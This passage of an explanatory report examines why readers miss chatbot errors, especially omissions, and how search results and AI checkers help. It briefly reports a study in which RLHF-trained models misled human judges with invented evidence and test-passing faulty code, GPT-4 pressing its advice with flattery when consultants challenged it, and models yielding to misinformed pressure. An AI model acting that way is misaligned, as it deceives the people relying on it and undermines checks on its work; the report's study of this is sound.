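| Short | 25% (13–42) | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71) | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49) | 21% | 0.3 |

With short answers, people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all. They did best with medium-length ones, but the intervals overlap, and with only seven flawed answers across three groups, one or two easy questions could have produced that result. Even the "long" answers were no longer than a paragraph or two, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers that fill several screens.

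The study's design also made detailed explanations more likely to help readers than they usually would be. Friedman and colleagues left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so a reader who followed the reasoning could see the mismatch. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a chatbot makes a mistake early in its reasoning, its conclusion will often agree with it, so a longer explanation may contain no contradiction for readers to notice.

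The two experiments are compatible if detail mainly helps readers who can check it. Friedman and colleagues' questions included the statements that people had to reason about, while Steyvers and colleagues' questions required outside knowledge that most participants didn't have.

Asking a chatbot for shorter answers also has a drawback. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers scored better than verbose ones for keeping to their sources, but only because they made fewer claims. After an adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored better. A short answer about ibuprofen has fewer doses to get wrong, but it is more likely to leave out the warning about ulcers, and a missing warning is among the hardest errors for a reader to notice.

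## Do errors get harder to notice as AI models improve?

For each kind of error, the number that readers miss is the number that chatbots make multiplied by the share that readers overlook. Readers miss most omissions, but this would matter little if chatbots rarely left out anything important.

Newer models make fewer errors, but readers may miss a larger share of the ones that remain. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues both that the remaining errors sound more convincing and that people might stop checking a tool that is usually right.

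### How common is each kind of error?

In the most detailed count, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. The transcripts did not support 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and the notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

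Omissions therefore look about twice as common, but their rate is a percentage of the sentences in the transcript (110 on average), while the rate of unsupported sentences is a percentage of the sentences in the note (29 on average). Each note contained an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.4 unsupported sentences, a ratio of nine to one. For major errors, which could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, the ratio was only about three to one, because the doctors rated 44% of the unsupported sentences as major but only 17% of the omissions.

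The table shows these major errors multiplied by miss rates from two earlier experiments. The online workers judged moral reasoning in the experiment by Park and colleagues, and the three clinicians checked AI summaries against their sources in the one by Bedi and colleagues.

| Major errors per 100 notes | Unsupported sentences | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the AI | 19 | 64 |
| Missed at the online workers' rates (34% and 61%) | 6 | 39 |
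| Missed at the clinicians' rates (53% and 50%) | 10 | 32 |

These estimates are rough because neither group read these notes. Fewer than half of the unsupported sentences were fabrications, and another 30% contradicted what someone had said in the consultation, although the online workers missed contradictions about as often as fabrications. At either set of rates, most of the major errors that go unnoticed are omissions, mainly because omissions are more common. The clinicians missed both kinds about equally often.

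The mix of errors depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 setups on 25 consultations each. One setup, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major unsupported sentences and 47 major omissions. Another produced two major unsupported sentences and no major omissions, reversing the usual order, in which omissions are more common. The totals above include all the setups, good and bad. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

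Other evidence on medical notes mostly agrees. In each of the three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up more than half of all errors. In their own check of 565 notes from three commercial products, they found at least one verified failure in 31.3%, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that notes written by people also leave things out, with an average of one error and four omissions per note.

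Outside medical notes, omissions may not be the most common problem. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess chatbots' answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). But journalists can overlook omissions too, so the last figure may be too low.

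Park and colleagues call omissions the most frequent error in models' reasoning, but their figures are hard to interpret. They report omissions in 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six models. In a follow-up test of one of those models, GPT-5.2, only 19% to 26% of its reasoning contained any error. These results are consistent if the 56% to 68% is a share of the errors rather than of all the reasoning. In that case, about one in seven of GPT-5.2's explanations had an omission. Even that rate may be too high, because the AI judge that labeled the errors also flagged errors in 20% of the reasoning that people had confirmed was error-free. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the judge's labels in a sample, but the labels are still a weak basis for an exact rate.

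Overall error rates vary even more than the mix of errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses to clinicians in African primary care. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, the number of inaccurate answers out of 24 ranged from none for GPT-5.4 Thinking to nine for DeepSeek-V3.2. With so few answers, a model that made no errors could still have a true error rate of about one in ten.

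### What do newer models still get wrong?

Some of the latest models guess much less than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate". The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, rather than how many of its answers are wrong.

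When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published the same month, reported a rate of 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60% for GPT-6 Sol. The firm then dropped the questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not directly comparable.

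A model that knows more does not always make fewer errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the newer questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered 22% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest.

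The more cautious model has a further advantage for readers. If its answer has "I don't know" in place of a date, readers can see that the date is missing, but they get no such sign when a date is wrong.

Newer models also still fail at easy tasks some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are simple for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The tasks came in groups of four similar ones, and those models averaged only 86% when they had to solve all four tasks in a group four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 points on single tries and by 29 points on this stricter measure.

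When one of the 12 best models failed any task in a group of four, in most cases it failed only one and solved the other three every time. A user who had seen it solve those three would have good reason to trust its answer to the fourth, and could easily be misled.

Many of the wrong answers were also close to the right ones. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge classify the wrong answers, and it found that 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element (a second judge found 32%). In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. Readers make the same mistake in the Moses illusion, so they could well accept such an answer.

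Stronger models may also make fewer of the errors that readers can find by comparing two sentences. The judge identified 132 failures in simple text procedures, such as reordering letters. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures.

None of this proves that errors are becoming harder to notice. Kelly and colleagues compared models with one another and did not test whether people noticed the failures. They also chose tasks that some models had already failed, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, a mistake a person could often catch by looking at the picture.

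### Do people miss rare errors more often?

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* by having people look for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
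| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Wolfe and colleagues later found that false alarms also fall when targets are rare. This suggests that people become less willing to report a target, rather than less able to tell one from the background. Part of the effect may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, largely removed the effect by letting people correct a response they had just made.

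The effect could be weaker for someone reading a chatbot's answer, who is not pressing a key hundreds of times. It could also be stronger, because people who expect no errors may not search at all. The reading experiments described so far did not compare rare errors with common ones, and in most, the share of answers with errors was far higher than a good chatbot would produce (nine in ten in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues). If readers also miss errors more often when they are rare, these experiments overestimate how well people catch errors in daily use.

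The closest evidence is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess résumés with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse one. This supports the claim that people check less when an AI is usually right, though the recruiters were judging applicants rather than looking for errors in text.

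Whether people check AI answers depends on more than the AI's accuracy. Axios describes a 2026 paper in which service workers failed to validate AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### Does training make errors more convincing?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they approve of. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, training could reward the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

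In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with three to ten minutes for each answer. The models answered questions about a long passage or wrote computer programs. Training made them better at persuading people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

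The trained models defended wrong answers about the passages with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Some of their faulty programs passed the tests people wrote for them, and the code was often harder to read. Changes like these would make reasoning errors difficult to find.

But the result is now in doubt. Researchers who later examined the code reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and encouraged the models to exploit flaws in the scoring. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the effect. The models were also small, and the time limits made the answers hard to check. Training for approval could still make errors more convincing, because it rewards convincing answers, but this study is not strong evidence that it happens in current chatbots.

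### Can fewer errors still mean less harm?

Even if people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, they may miss fewer in total. In the baggage experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as tools became rarer, but the number of missed tools fell from 35 to 3 per 1,000 pictures.

A miss rate also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much worse readers can get. The online workers already missed 61% of omissions, so if a new model made half as many, fewer would get past them even if they missed every one. They missed only 34% of fabrications, so the model would have to make about two-thirds fewer of those to guarantee the same result.

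This reasoning works for one kind of error at a time, and it can fail when a model improves on one kind but not another. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 fabrications and 40 omissions in 1,000 answers. At the online workers' miss rates, about 31 of these errors go unnoticed. A new version makes only five fabrications but still makes 40 omissions. Because readers see fewer obvious mistakes, they check less carefully and miss 60% of the fabrications and 85% of the omissions. Now 37 errors go unnoticed, even though the new version makes a quarter fewer errors. These error counts and the later miss rates are invented, and nobody has shown that readers' attention drops this much.

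More use can also cancel out an improvement. If a model makes half as many errors per answer but people ask it three times as many questions, the total number of errors rises by half. But some of the answers will replace a worse source, such as a guess or an outdated web page, and the reader may still be better off for those.

The harm also depends on which errors get through. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of older GPT models, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Of the 120 answers about pancreatitis, seven carried a safety risk, which clinicians rated as low in all seven. But an average can hide a rare serious error, and Asgari and colleagues found that 286 of the 1,712 omissions in their notes could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

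## Which checks catch which kinds of error?

Each check catches only some kinds of error. Looking up the daily limit for ibuprofen will expose a wrong figure, but it may not show that an answer has left out the warning about stomach ulcers. When a check works, it also suggests why readers missed the error. If people notice a wrong date once they see the right one beside it, they probably missed the error because they didn't know the date.

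### Search results beside the answer

In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar, Lee and colleagues followed up the earlier experiment on slight and gross errors by giving some readers search results. They had three AI models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) write correct, slightly false and grossly false answers to 54 questions from TruthfulQA. Each of 560 US adults read nine answers, three of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5, as before.

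One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw Google's top three results for each question. The third group had to run a search, starting from a query already typed into a search bar, and upload a screenshot of what they found. Afterwards, everyone rated the AI system on qualities such as competence and reliability, also on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Average rating | No results (191 people) | Results shown (192) | Own search (177) |
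|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Grossly false answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| The AI system | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers but not correct ones, so they improved people's judgment. The gap in ratings between correct and slightly false answers roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when people were shown results and to 0.74 when they searched themselves. A general warning helped less in the earlier experiment, though that experiment used different answers.

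Lack of knowledge therefore explains some of the misses, but perhaps not all. About 91% of the searches turned up at least one correct answer, yet people still rated slightly false answers above the middle of the scale. Some may have found the right fact without noticing that the AI's answer differed from it. Others may have noticed a small error and still thought the answer mostly accurate. The study reports average ratings, not detection rates, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. People who enjoy hard thinking rated grossly false answers lower than other people did, but they didn't rate slightly false answers lower, which suggests that effort alone isn't enough to catch a small error.

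Only people who searched for themselves gave correct answers higher ratings, and they were also more confident in those ratings. The two sets of search results were about equally relevant and correct, so better results can't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people are wary when an AI system supplies the evidence that confirms its own answer.

Both groups with search results rated the AI system lower than the group without them. Six of every nine answers were false, so the low ratings were fair, and the group without results was too generous. But a developer who looked only at user ratings would conclude that search results had made the product worse. The extra work of reading the results may have lowered the ratings, but it probably isn't the main reason, because people who had to run their own searches rated the system no lower than those who were shown the results.

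The experiment shows what happens when people look at search results, but it doesn't show how often they would choose to. It also used questions for which the web usually has the right answer. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching made people more likely to believe misinformation because the results were poor. Every planted error was a false statement, so the experiment doesn't show whether search results help people notice omissions.

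### A second AI model as the checker

Companies often use a second AI model to check the first one's output, because people are too slow and expensive to check everything. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other differed by a single change. In the main test, 293 pairs had a fact deleted and 202 had something added or altered. The checker read each note alongside the transcript of the consultation.

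Researchers first measured how often a checker gave a flawed note a worse score than the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of an ordinary checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a checker sees one note, without an intact version to compare it with. The table shows how often some of the checkers flagged single notes, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

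| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a score for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Answers yes or no on accuracy and completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| Lists the facts, then checks each in separate stages | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Lists and checks the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The first two checkers had instructions to look for missing information, but they could barely tell notes with omissions from intact ones. The first checker could find false statements, however, even without a transcript to check against. It caught 51% of the errors in a sample of the MEDEC clinical texts, with a 10% false-alarm rate.

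Fox and colleagues explain that a model asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing in the note to examine. Human readers have much the same problem. The two better checkers replace that question with many smaller ones. In the version with separate stages, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another stage grades how serious it would be to omit each one. The checker then looks for each fact in the note, such as the patient's allergy to clindamycin, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

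Giving a checker the list helps less than also having it judge each fact separately. When an ordinary checker received the list but still gave one overall score, its result on a smaller set of pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A checker that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. Averaging the verdicts lost much of this gain because the averages were so close, with intact notes containing 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. One missing allergy hardly changes an overall impression, which may also be why readers who judge an answer as a whole overlook it.

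However, going through a list of what should be in a note does little to expose content that doesn't belong there. The checker with separate stages scored 0.80 on omissions but only 0.66 on added or altered content, the reverse of the usual pattern. The single prompt scored 0.98 on added or altered content and 0.67 on omissions, so neither method was best at both.

Even the better checkers missed most omissions. Of the omissions graded critical, the single prompt caught 59% and the staged version 40%. The single prompt flagged only 7% of notes in which the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere, though a careful reader of such a note might not be misled. The single prompt also had to be adjusted for real notes from commercial products, because its original rule would have flagged 44% of those in which Fox and colleagues' earlier audit had found nothing wrong.

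The model matters too. With an ordinary prompt, a checker from the Gemini family flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of intact ones, much better than the first two checkers in the table. It was still far better at catching added or altered content than omissions. Another of the checkers, which Fox's company, Composo, uses in its own product, scored 0.52 on omissions, barely above chance.

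Park and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave six models the flawed moral reasoning that people had read. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of fabrications, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Repeating the check helped only a little. In a smaller test with five separate attempts per item, the checker found every contradiction each time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts.

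Better instructions helped more, up to a point. The d′ values below again come from the reported rates.

| Instructions to the checker | Omissions flagged | Error-free reasoning flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Description of each kind of error | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Specific search for omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Describing the kinds of error made the checker much better at recognizing omissions. When told to search for omissions, it caught more of them but also flagged half of the sound reasoning, and it became slightly worse at telling the two apart. That instruction could still be worth using where a missed omission is dangerous and somebody has time to review the false alarms.

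Changing the instructions helped much less in Fox and colleagues' study. This may be because a model can often work out a missing step from the rest of a short argument. It can't work out a patient's allergy from the rest of a medical note, so it has to look in the transcript.

An ordinary AI checker is therefore most useful for catching contradictions and false statements. It is least useful for catching omissions, which readers also tend to miss, unless it checks the answer against a list of what it should contain.

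### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

An easier check is to challenge the chatbot in the same conversation. Axios reported in May 2026 that this can backfire, citing a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Walsh gives a fuller account in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers works. In the study, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies when consultants questioned its advice.

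When a consultant first challenged an answer, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologized and offered flattery and reassurance, but kept the conclusion. It responded to further questions with a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. Consultants who had asked for a check therefore got a longer argument for the same answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident whether or not the answer is right, so this kind of reply could make an error harder to notice.

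The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how often people gave in, because neither account reports how many consultants dropped a correct objection. Stephen Downes, a writer on online education, objects that the model dates from 2023. He also objects that the business problem may have had no correct answer, so defending a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. The number of consultants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 instead of 72, but the 72 may cover only those who tried to validate the answers.

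Chatbots can also fail in the opposite way. The University of Arizona news release *Study* reports that seven AI models gave way to misinformed pressure and argument in tests, so someone who wrongly challenges a correct answer may talk the chatbot out of it.

Whether a chatbot keeps or withdraws an answer when asked if it is sure is weak evidence about whether the answer was right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and, when asked, keeps 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It then keeps 810 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 93% of the answers it keeps are right, compared with 90% of all its answers. It also withdraws 90 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so most of the answers it withdraws were right.

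Walsh passes on advice to check facts outside the chat and have separate AI systems criticize the output. Using a separate system avoids the argument with the original chatbot, but an ordinary system will probably still miss omissions.

### Checking the ibuprofen answer

The table applies a different question to each flawed version of the ibuprofen answer.

| Kind of error | Question to ask | What it turns up | Tested on people? |
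|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Before reading: what must any answer about this drug cover? | "Who should not take it" is on the list but not in the answer | Not with AI answers; a similar cue helped shoppers |
| Contradiction | Do the figures agree with one another? | Eight 200 mg tablets come to 1,600 mg, above the stated limit | Not this question; readers asked about errors in general caught 69% |
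| Factual slip | What figure does a reliable source give? | 1,200 mg a day, not 2,100 mg | Partly; search results lowered ratings of slightly false answers |
| Fabrication | Can I find the trial itself? | No sign of the 2021 trial in Leeds | Not for invented trials; search results helped with grossly false answers |
| Reasoning error | Could the reason be true and the conclusion false? | One extra tablet may do no harm, but doubling every dose can mean 2,400 mg a day | No; programmers used counterexamples, but mostly once they already suspected a mistake |

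The question about omissions comes first because reading an answer changes what people think a complete answer would include, as it did for the students who read about bicycles.

Readers can ask "Who should not take it?" without knowing that ibuprofen is risky for people with ulcers. They only need to know that some people shouldn't take some drugs. They can then look for this information in the answer, much as the better AI checkers look for each fact on their list. But readers can still miss a specific omission when the question is this broad. If the answer warns about ulcers and kidney conditions but leaves out asthma, which the NHS page also lists, a reader with asthma might tick that item and move on. It is safer for readers to add their own conditions and medicines to their checklist.

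Checking whether the answer contradicts itself is quickest, since it needs only the answer and some arithmetic. It won't catch a wrong limit if the tablet doses are wrong in the same way, so the reader needs a source outside the chat to catch that error. Searching for the trial is less conclusive because a real trial can be hard to find, but a health claim that depends on a trial nobody can find is still a poor reason to take a drug.

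To catch the reasoning error, the reader has to work out what following the advice would mean in practice, which here is twice the daily limit. Looking up the premise doesn't help, because the premise is true.

Few people will ask five questions about every answer, and Axios notes that double-checking can use up the time AI saves. A reader with time for only one check should probably read the whole NHS page on ibuprofen instead of searching it for a single number. The page gives both the daily limit and the warning about ulcers, so reading it all can reveal a wrong figure and an omission.
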